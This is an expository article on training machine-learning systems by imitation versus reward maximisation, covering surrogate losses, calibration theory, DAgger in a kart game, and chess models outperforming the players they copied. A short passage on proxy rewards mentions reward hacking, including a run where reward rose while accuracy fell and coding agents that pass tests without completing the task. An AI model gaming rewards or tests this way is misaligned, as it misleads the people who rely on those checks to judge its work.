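# Learning by imitation versus optimising the objective directly, and where each fails

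## Objectives, surrogate losses, imitation and reward

Imitation and reward maximisation are two ways of training a machine-learning system. A system that learns by imitation adjusts itself until it reproduces examples of good behaviour, such as a driver's steering, a chess player's moves or a translator's sentences. A system that learns by reward maximisation makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and adjusts itself to raise its average score. Many current language models are trained in both ways. In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) sorts the later training of such models into three kinds: copying examples, tuning against a learned judge of quality, and tuning against a program such as a unit test.

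Both approaches train a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability in each situation. A chess policy gives each legal move a probability in a given position. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the output is the next word or piece of a word. In imitation learning, the policy copies the behaviour of a person or model called the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as approximating the demonstrator's policy from a record of its behaviour, typically pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took there. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give high probability to the recorded actions.

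The true objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Much of the difficulty of training comes from the difference between that objective and the quantity the training procedure can optimise.

### Why a count of correct answers has no useful gradient

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope measures how quickly the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats.

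The most natural measure of success is the number of correct answers, but gradient descent cannot optimise it because its slope is always either zero or undefined. Suppose a spam filter labels a message as spam when its score is above zero, and one spam message scores −0.30. A small change to the parameters raises the score to −0.29. This is an improvement, but the filter still misses the message, so the number of correct answers stays the same and its slope is zero. The number jumps when the score crosses zero, and the slope is undefined at that point.

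Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, use labels of +1 and −1 and define the margin as the label times the model's score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a positive one, so its graph is a step with no useful gradient. Finding the model with the fewest errors is also computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

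A surrogate loss is a quantity that training minimises in place of the objective because it has a usable gradient. The logistic loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^−m). Every small increase in m lowers it, from 2.13 at m = −2 to 0.69 at m = 0 and 0.13 at m = 2. Another common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which has a kink at m = 1 but a slope of −1 everywhere to the left of it.

More elaborate measures of success have the same defect. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (Patel, 2023) discusses edit distance, the number of additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Researchers use it to score programs that read words in photographs, but they usually train those programs on a character-by-character surrogate. In one of Patel's examples, two wrong readings have the same edit distance but very different surrogate losses,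 and a third reading is correct but the surrogate still penalises it for lack of confidence. Patel also took models already trained on the usual surrogate and trained them further, on the same data, using a second network that had learned to approximate edit distance. This improved total edit distance by up to 39% in relative terms.

A model can also be trained on the task loss directly, without a surrogate. In *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization*, Song, Schwing and colleagues (2016) prove that the gradient of the average task loss can be found by comparing the output the model ranks highest with the one it would rank highest if its scores included a tiny multiple of the task loss. The second output can be hard to find, and they had to design a special algorithm to do so for average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones.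 The policy gradient, explained in the translation case, needs only sampled outputs and their rewards.

### When the surrogate picks the wrong model

Surrogate and objective can part even for a model as small as f(x) = wx. It has one parameter, w, and answers +1 when wx is positive and −1 when wx is negative. Take four examples, three of them at x = 1 with label +1 and one at x = 10 with label −1. Any positive w answers +1 everywhere and gets 75% right. Any negative w gets 25% right. The total logistic loss is

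3 log(1 + e^−w) + log(1 + e^10w).

At w = 0 the surrogate loss has slope −3/2 + 10/2 = 3.5, so it falls as w drops below zero. Its minimum is 2.51, near w = −0.16, compared with 2.77 at w = 0 and 10.9 at w = 1. Gradient descent would easily find that minimum and return the classifier that is right a quarter of the time. The odd example is ten times as far from zero as the others, so a change in w moves its score ten times as much. The surrogate loss is therefore lower with three small errors than with one large one, whereas the 0–1 loss counts every error equally.

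The failure comes from combining this loss with a model that is too simple. Adding a second parameter, so that f(x) = wx + b, removes the conflict. With w = −1 and b = 5, the score is 4 at x = 1 and −5 at x = 10. All four answers are then right, and scaling up both parameters drives the logistic loss towards zero.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that there is no limit to how badly a linear model can classify when it is chosen by minimising a convex surrogate loss. A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downwards, so descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. In the paper's example, 99% of the data lie very close to zero, with positive labels just to the right and negative labels just to the left. The other 1% is split between x = 1 and x = −1, with the labels reversed. A rule that answers +1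 to the right of zero and −1 to the left errs on 1% of cases. If the 99% lie closer to zero than about 0.01, minimising any of the usual convex surrogates selects the opposite rule, which errs on 99%.

The guarantee holds again when the good classifier has a wide margin. Suppose the inputs are scaled to length at most 1, and some linear rule classifies all but a fraction ν of the data correctly with a margin of at least 1/B. The minimiser of the hinge loss then misclassifies less than (B + 1)ν of the data, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex surrogate has a guarantee better than about half that bound. With ν = 1% and B = 10, the hinge bound is 11%. With B = 100, roughly the situation in their construction, the bound is 101%, so it guarantees nothing.

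### Classification calibration

The classical result on when a surrogate is safe comes from Bartlett and colleagues. Consider one situation in which the label is +1 with probability η. The best answer is +1 if η exceeds one half and −1 if it falls short. Write φ for the surrogate loss as a function of the margin. A score α in this situation then has expected loss

η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α).

The loss φ is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest expected loss achievable with the wrong sign of α is strictly higher than the lowest achievable with any α. A convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. The logistic loss is calibrated, since its slope at zero is −1/2. A loss equal to e^−2α for negative α and e^−α otherwise is convex and decreasing everywhere, but it is not calibrated because it is not differentiable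 at zero.

If the surrogate loss φ is calibrated, driving its expected value to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum, whatever the distribution of the data. The theorem also bounds the gap in error rate. If a model's expected hinge loss is within 0.01 of the best possible, its error rate is also within 0.01 of the best possible. With the squared hinge loss, the same gap of 0.01 only guarantees an error rate within 0.1 of the best possible, because the bound is the square root of the gap.

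The theorem assumes that the model can be any function, so it can score each x independently. The model wx cannot do that, since its score at 10 is always ten times its score at 1, so the logistic loss can be calibrated and still pick the wrong w. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) shows that if the set of models is limited only in which regions the classifier may mark as positive, only hinge losses keep the guarantee. If the functional form of the score is also fixed, even the hinge loss can fail. It fails on the four examples above, where its minimum is at w = −0.1, which again gets 25% right.

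A simple model can still classify well. In simulations from *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022), models of the wrong form approached the best possible error rate when the input features were uncorrelated, though they never reached the lowest possible surrogate loss. When the features were correlated, they reached neither.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Imitation also uses a surrogate loss, cross-entropy. For each recorded action y that the demonstrator took in situation x, the loss is −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and 4.6 (with natural logarithms) if it was 0.01. With only two possible actions, cross-entropy is the logistic loss.

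A demonstration shows only the action chosen, without the probabilities behind it, but over many visits to the same situation the frequencies recover them. If the demonstrator takes action y with probability p(y), the policy's average cost is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y),

which is the cross-entropy of q relative to p. It splits into two parts, H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q). The first is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which measures how far q lies from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

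Suppose a demonstrator, with distribution p, picks action A 40% of the time and action B 60%. A policy q that picks each action half the time has a KL divergence, KL(p‖q), of 0.02 nats, while one that picks A 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.75. KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping p and q changes the second figure to 0.55. If the policy gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes, KL(p‖q) is infinite. A policy trained on cross-entropy therefore keeps some probability on every action it has seen the demonstrator take, including mistakes.

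### The imitation ceiling

The mathematics of cross-entropy limits the reward that exact copying can achieve. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states this limit as its first proposition and proves it in three steps.

Suppose the data come from k demonstrators with policies f₁, …, f_k, and in each situation a demonstrator chosen uniformly at random supplies the action. The data then follow the average policy, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

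With unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy, training reaches the minimum cross-entropy. The KL divergence is then zero, so the copy equals the average policy.

Now let r(x, y) be the reward for output y in situation x. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by the probabilities the policy gives them. It is therefore linear in those probabilities, and the expected reward of an average of policies is the average of their expected rewards:

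R(copy) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

Even with unlimited data, a model that copies several demonstrators gets only the average of their expected rewards. That average is lower than the best demonstrator's expected reward unless all of them are equally good.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5. One demonstrator chooses A 20% of the time and averages 0.6; another chooses it 60% of the time and averages 0.8. Together they choose A 40% of the time. A policy trained to imitate them both does the same and averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is better than the weaker demonstrator but worse than the stronger. Choosing A with probability p gives an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.5p, so a reward maximiser always chooses A, which neither demonstrator did, and gets 1.

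The proposition holds under assumptions that practice often breaks:

- The fit is exact. A real model has finite data and limited capacity, and it smooths over what it has seen, which may help or hurt.
- The copy draws its outputs from the distribution it has learned. Favouring its most probable outputs makes it a different policy, and the chess case turns on this.
- Demonstrators contribute evenly in every situation. If each one supplied data only where they were strong, the copy would inherit the strong part of each and could beat them all. Zhang and colleagues mention the possibility and leave its analysis to later work.
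- The situations at test time do not depend on the policy. A driver's steering decides what the driver sees next, and the proof does not cover that.

The theorem that establishes this ceiling thus applies to an idealised copy of the expert. Practitioners commonly assume a looser version. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, for example, write that an imitator is by design not generally meant to outperform its expert, though they also list methods that add other mechanisms to do so.

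### True objective and proxy reward

The reward maximiser in the example earned 1 because the reward was correct, but rewards are usually not quite correct. A proxy reward stands in for the true objective and can differ from it. Designers use a surrogate loss because the objective has no usable gradient, whereas they use a proxy reward because measuring the objective is impossible, or impractical to do often enough.

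In image compression, for example, the true objective is for a compressed picture to look to people like the original, but engineers commonly score it with formulas for image similarity. Patel reports a picture for which the compression method BPG ranked third of four by one such formula, MS-SSIM, but first according to five human judges. When people had to pick which of two compressed images was closer to the original, such formulas predicted their choice only slightly better than chance.

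Suppose a faulty measurement in the two-action example gives B a reward of 1.2 instead of 0.5. The reward maximiser then always chooses B, earning a proxy reward of 1.2 but a true reward of only 0.5. The imitating policy still earns a true reward of 0.7, because imitation doesn't use the measurement. How well a policy can perform is limited by the demonstrators under imitation and by the reward under reward maximisation. Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective is called reward hacking, and it is clearest in coding agents.

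Eight cases test different parts of these results. Kart driving tests whether a policy that copies well moment by moment still drives well once its own small errors affect which situations it encounters. Chess models that copy weak players test the assumption about sampling, and language models that learn from stronger models' answers test how much of a demonstrator's ability carries over when its outputs are copied. In machine translation and Go, researchers trained networks both by imitation and to optimise a score, so the difference can be measured. In mathematics, the reward is close to the true objective because a program can check the final answer. No program can check a summary or a chat reply that way, so the reward comes from a model of human preference, and these tasks test how far a policy can optimise this reward before quality falls. For coding agents, the reward comes from a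 set of tests, which an agent may pass without completing the task.

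## Driving a kart by copying a human driver

The proof of the imitation ceiling does not apply to driving, where each turn of the wheel changes what the driver sees next. A policy can closely match a human's actions on the human's own laps and still drive much worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated this in a racing game and introduced DAgger, a training method that largely fixes the problem.

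### The Star Track experiment

The game was Super Tux Kart, which resembles Mario Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed, so the policy only had to steer. The track, Star Track, floats in space, and the kart can fall off at any point. When it does, the game puts it back in the centre of the track. Ross and colleagues measured the average number of falls per lap.

A human demonstrator supplied the correct joystick position, a number between −1 and 1, for each image from the game. The policy took the three colour values of every pixel in the image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and computed the steering as a weighted sum of those 1,425 numbers plus a constant. Training chose the weights that minimised the squared difference between the policy's steering and the human's, with a small penalty on large weights. The policy updated its steering five times a second, and one lap supplied about 1,000 training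 examples.

With behavioural cloning, training on more human laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the laps being so similar. A competent driver stays well inside the track, so twenty laps contain much the same images as one, and few or none show how to steer back from the edge.

The same failure occurred in the platform game Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up right against one, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, and it often stayed stuck there. More demonstrations did not help here either.

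### How small errors compound

Let T be the number of steps in an episode, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability, per step, that the copy disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The argument is short if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Until their first disagreement, the copy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations. The chance that they disagree anywhere in the episode is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. After a disagreement, the copy may be in a situation it wasn't trained on, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost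 is therefore at most T × Tε.

For example, suppose the copy has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step episode, and its first error ruins every step from then on. The chance that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99^t. Adding these chances for t = 1 to 100 gives 62.8 good steps, so the copy loses about 37 steps on average. If it instead recovers immediately from each error, it loses only the steps on which it errs, an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1.

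The bound T²ε equals 100 in this example, which is uninformative because an episode has only 100 steps to lose. The bound is more useful at lower error rates. At 0.1%, it is 10, and the expected loss without recovery is 4.9 steps. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises that loss to 18.8, almost four times as much. With immediate recovery, the loss only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

The quadratic growth can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. With ε = 1%, the program makes one mistake per hundred predictions when it receives the correct previous output. When it uses its own previous output instead, his formula gives about 29 mistakes.

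*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) derives the square in another way, for tasks with no fixed end. In these tasks, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a factor γ, and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, replaces T. A small average difference in how the two policies act can grow by this factor as it changes which situations the copy meets, and by the same factor again as the lost reward accumulates.

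Xu and colleagues also analyse generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the demonstrator's and the copy earns reward when the classifier fails. This method compares the situations reached as well as the actions taken, and its bound contains the factor only once. The copy has to practise in the environment, but the demonstrator need not supply more labels.

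### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, asks the demonstrator for the right action in situations that the copy itself has reached. In the kart experiment it worked as follows:

1. The human drives one lap, and the first policy trains on the recorded images and steering.
2. The policy drives a lap. The human supplies the correct steering for each image, but the policy stays in control.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones.
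4. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the experimenters keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If an early policy drifts towards the left edge, the next training set contains images from the left edge paired with the steering that leads back to the centre.

After five rounds the DAgger policy almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. Ross and colleagues also tested SMILe, an earlier method that, like DAgger, collects labels where the copy drives, but produces a random mixture of policies. With the same amount of data per round, SMILe still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds, partly because the mixture sometimes chose a bad action.

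DAgger also did best in Super Mario Bros., where the stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Its best version, in which the planner shared control during the early rounds, covered 3,030 units on average. When the copy had sole control after the first round, it covered 2,980, possibly because much of the early data then showed Mario stuck in one place.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where a program read a word one letter at a time. A program that ignored the previous letter identified 82% of characters correctly. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The program's earlier predictions affect only a small part of its input in this task, so errors compound less.

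Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger rests on two ideas. The first is to measure ε in the situations that the copy reaches, rather than in those that the demonstrator reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Start with an episode in which the demonstrator makes every decision, then hand the steps to the copy one at a time, from the first to the last. Each handover adds at most u times the probability that the copy chooses a different action at that step. Over T steps this gives

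expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + uTε.

If the demonstrator can undo any mistake with a penalty of at most u = 3, then 100 steps with a 1% error rate add a total penalty of at most 3, and this bound grows linearly with the number of steps. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes T²ε again.

The second idea explains why repeated retraining makes ε small in the copy's own situations. Each new policy is the best fit to all the examples so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader in online learning. For a suitable loss, the average error of the successive policies, each measured in the situations it reached itself, approaches the error of the best single policy on the whole collection. At least one of the policies must therefore do well in the situations it reaches. The argument works only if some policy of the chosen kind can fit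 the demonstrator's labels across all those situations. In theory the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, although fifteen were enough for a kart lap of about 1,000 steps.

DAgger needs a demonstrator who can keep labelling new situations throughout training. That can be expensive or impossible, so it matters whether ordinary demonstrations could be enough.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

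Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that demonstrations alone are enough under certain conditions. The older bound limits the damage that a given error rate ε can do, while Foster and colleagues asked how much damage remains after training on n complete demonstrations.

Let R be the largest total reward an episode can give, and let |Π| be the number of policies the model can represent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

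demonstrator's expected reward − copy's expected reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The length of the episode does not appear in this bound. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Training minimises the log loss, which is the cross-entropy used in ordinary imitation.
- The model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. This condition is called realisability.
- The demonstrator is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same situation.
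- The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R.

The number of policies must also not grow with the length of the episode, T. This is reasonable to expect when the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a language model. If the model has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic penalty can return.

For a class of a million policies, δ = 5% and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 1.4% of R, whether each episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the episode length T, so the bound grows linearly with T. In typical cases, DAgger's bound grows at least as fast.

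Errors do more damage in long episodes, but they are also easier to detect. A policy that errs on 1% of steps will disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in 63% of 100-step episodes. If the model can represent a policy that never disagrees, a modest number of demonstrations will be enough to identify it as the better one. Log loss compares policies over whole episodes, because the sum of −log q over all the steps equals −log of the probability that the policy gave to the full action sequence.

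The proof also avoids the usual penalty for moving from the demonstrator's situations to the copy's. The demonstrator and the copy meet the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is the same whichever is acting. The reward lost is at most R times that probability. Foster and colleagues bound the probability using the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The reward lost is at most 4R times this squared distance, which training with log loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

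If training reproduces every demonstrated action exactly, counting errors gives a similar guarantee. When training is imperfect, a small excess in the log loss of the whole episode still rules out the extra factor of T that a small error rate per step can allow.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy other networks. They varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the copy's shortfall, and in Beamrider they slightly reduced it. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, but so did the complexity of the network needed to represent the demonstrator. The copy always had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the realisability assumption held by design.

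They also proved that no method can improve on linear growth for every class of policies, even if the demonstrator labels the situations the copy gets into. If the demonstrator's actions are partly random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², even with the labelling that DAgger uses. The number grows linearly again if no single action can change the expected future reward by much.

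These results suggest that behavioural cloning failed on Star Track because a weighted sum of 1,425 colour values probably cannot reproduce a human's steering. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε₀ of steps, the bound for training by counting errors includes a term proportional to RTε₀, which no amount of data removes. That would fit the fact that extra laps did not help, and is compatible with Ross and colleagues' explanation that the laps were too similar. Squared error is a less likely cause, since Foster and colleagues found that it performed about as well as log loss in the walking task and a simple driving task.

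### Whether the student can represent the demonstrator

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much realisability matters in language models. They improved a base model with reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, and used the improved model as the demonstrator. Then they trained the original base model on the demonstrator's answers. The student could represent the demonstrator's policy because both models had the same architecture and starting point.

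The tasks were mathematics problems and Countdown, a number puzzle in which the model must combine given integers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). Ordinary training on the demonstrator's answers raised the student's accuracy to the demonstrator's. On-policy distillation, in which a student trains on its own outputs using the demonstrator's scores, was neither more accurate nor faster.

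Imitation fell well short when the student could not represent the source of the demonstrations. For one set of school mathematics problems, that source was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of them. For Countdown, it was a set of ground-truth solutions. These sources also differed in style from the first kind of demonstrator, so the experiment does not fully isolate the cause.

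A theorem in the same paper shows that representability can matter even in a task with a single step, where errors have no chance to compound. Imagine that each problem has two correct answers, one of which the student cannot produce. The demonstrator gives that answer 99% of the time and the other correct answer 1% of the time. The student can produce the second answer or a wrong one, and only one demonstration in a hundred shows which is which. Let C be the ratio by which the demonstrator under-represents the best answers available to the student, here 100. For N demonstrations, the student's expected shortfall can be at least of the order of

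min{1, C log|Π| / N}.

The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows in proportion to C, even though the demonstrator is always right and a perfect student policy exists. Online access solves this example easily because the student can propose an answer and learn the probability the demonstrator gives it, which is 1% for the correct one and zero for the wrong one.

If a student cannot represent its demonstrator, online imitation still works when the demonstrator's scores favour high-reward policies among those the student can represent, but it can fail otherwise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with actions that are points (x, y) and a reward of 1 if y is at least zero. The demonstrator chooses points scattered around (−2, 2). If the student's points must centre on x = 0, the closest match to the demonstrator is centred on (0, 2) and earns 0.977 on average. If the centre must have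 equal coordinates, the closest match is (0, 0), which earns 0.5. A centre at (2, 2) would earn 0.977, but it is further from the demonstrator.

The choice of demonstrator also affected results in practice. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, on-policy distillation from one 7-billion-parameter model raised a student model's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while distillation from another model of the same size raised it only to 27.1%.

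### The demonstrator's level remains the target

The guarantees of Ross and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues compare the copy with its demonstrator, who may be unskilled. In the kart experiment, DAgger learned only from the human's steering, and the number of falls was used only to evaluate the policy. If the human had regularly steered too wide on one bend and run off the track, more rounds of DAgger would have taught the copy to do the same. DAgger can remove the shortfall caused by compounding errors, but its labels contain no information about how to drive better than the person who supplies them.

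## Chess models that outplay the players they copied

A program that copies weak chess players can beat every one of them if it favours its most probable moves. Neither DAgger nor exact copying makes a policy better than its best demonstrator, but that limit applies only to copies that sample from the probabilities they have learned.

### The ChessFormer experiment

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict human chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess's records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. Each network had 50 million parameters and was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. A chess rating estimates a player's strength from their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% of the available points.

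The resulting models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, read each game as a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". Their training data included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the board positions or the rules.

The researchers measured the models' strength by playing them against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. Each model played 100 games against each of levels 1, 3 and 5. The researchers had rated those levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against Maia, a family of networks that copy human players of known strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

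ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but only when a setting called temperature was almost zero. At that setting, ChessFormer 1000 was rated more than 400 points higher than any player whose games it had copied. ChessFormer 1500 was no stronger than the best players in its data.

### Temperature as a vote

Temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a program favours its most probable outputs. The usual method raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1, nothing changes. Suppose a model gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. At τ = 0.5 it plays A 69% of the time, at τ = 0.1 it plays A 98% of the time, and at τ = 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, it practically always plays A. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

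Under the ceiling's assumptions, the model learns the players' average policy. This is like an election in which each player can split one vote between several moves. At τ = 1, the model plays each move with probability equal to its share of the votes, while near τ = 0 it plays the move with the most votes.

For example, suppose that two players each find the correct move in a position 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first player always makes one mistake and the second always makes another. Averaged across both players, the correct move is played 40% of the time and each mistake 30%. A low-temperature copy of both players therefore always picks the correct move, while a copy of either one alone would always pick that player's mistake.

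Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at τ = 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. In each position they also sampled 100 moves from the same model at τ = 1, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top-rated move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gain of about two percentage points is an average per move, so it can add up over a game, and these games averaged 38 moves.

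The gain varied by position and exceeded five points in some. In one position from the paper, Black's queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the probability shifts to a safe move that takes a pawn and gives check. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

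The vote is literal only in positions that many players have reached. Between about move 16 and the endgame, most positions in the data are unique, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal representations, positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together, which suggests how the model could pool players' choices from different positions.

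### When the most probable move is good enough

*Transcendence* gives three propositions about when a copy sampled at low temperature outperforms its demonstrators. They rely on the same idealising assumptions as the imitation ceiling, except that the copy's temperature can be changed.

Proposition 2 gives the general condition for a copy to beat the best demonstrator at every temperature τ below some threshold. Such a threshold exists if and only if the policy that always plays the copy's most probable move, choosing at random between ties, has a higher expected reward than the best demonstrator. This is because the copy's move probabilities approach that policy's as τ approaches zero, so its expected reward approaches that policy's too. The condition concerns the average over all positions, so the copy may do worse in some as long as it gains more in others.

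Proposition 3 applies this to a single noisy expert, who picks a legal move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 13%, and every other move has 3%. The expert is wrong 87% of the time, but the best move is still the most probable one, so a copy sampled at low temperature always plays it.

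Proposition 4 covers several experts, each of whom plays perfectly in one type of position and at random in all the others. With ten experts and 30 legal moves, averaging their move probabilities again gives the best move 13% and each of the others 3%. If the ten types are equally common, each expert finds the best move 13% of the time overall, as does a copy at τ = 1. At low temperature, the copy finds it every time. For the copy to outplay every expert, the test positions must include at least two of the types, because an expert tested only on their own type would already play perfectly.

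Both results depend on the mistakes being spread evenly over the other moves. Suppose the nine experts who do not understand a position all find the same bad move tempting and each play it 20% of the time. That move then gets 18% of the vote and the best move gets about 12.5%, so the low-temperature copy plays the bad move every time.

### When voting makes things worse

The same thing can happen with only two actions. As before, let A earn a reward of 1 and B earn 0.5. One player chooses A 50% of the time, and a better player chooses it 70% of the time and averages 0.85. A model that copies both chooses A 60% of the time and averages 0.8. Lowering the temperature raises its reward to 1, which is more than either player earns.

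The two players in the earlier example choose A 20% and 60% of the time, so their copy chooses A 40% of the time and averages 0.7. At low temperature, the copy always chooses B and earns 0.5, less than either player. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player but reinforces errors that most players share.

This may help explain why ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, using normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Variety fell as the rating cap rose, as they expected.

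That evidence is limited because it comes from three models and mostly covers openings and endgames, where positions recur often enough to count. Entropy also doesn't indicate whether a vote would help, since a 60–40 split has the same entropy whether it favours the better move or the worse one. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that a network of this size, playing without being given the board position, reaches its own limit near 1500.

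Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors in a later experiment, described in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, and trained the language model GPT-2 on text from these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experts' errors were independent by design, so they rarely agreed on a false answer.

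### When experts speak mainly about what they know

Real people often share misconceptions, but they may also say less about subjects they do not understand. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption that every demonstrator contributes equally in every situation, and show that this selectivity can let a copy beat its demonstrators even at τ = 1.

Take two experts, a and b. In situation x, let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the data that each supplies, with g_a + g_b = 1. The copy's expected reward in that situation is g_a r_a + g_b r_b, which can be rewritten as

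(r_a + r_b)/2 + (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)/2.

The first term is the plain average from the imitation ceiling. The second is positive when the better expert supplies more of the data. Abreu and colleagues prove that the second term's average over the test situations must be positive for the copy to beat both experts. The formula also implies that the copy beats both exactly when the average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) exceeds the gap between the two experts' overall rewards.

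Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 50%. If each expert supplies 80% of the answers in their own field, a model that imitates them both scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% without any change in temperature. If the experts supply equal numbers of answers in both fields, the model scores 50%.

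In the experiments, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. The trained model could still be highly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

### Estimating who is skilled

A training method can also try to work out which demonstrators deserve more weight. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this using only a record of who produced each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, assumes that every demonstrator mixes one ideal policy π* with random choice. If there are |A| possible actions, demonstrator i takes action a in situation s with probability

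ρ π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|.

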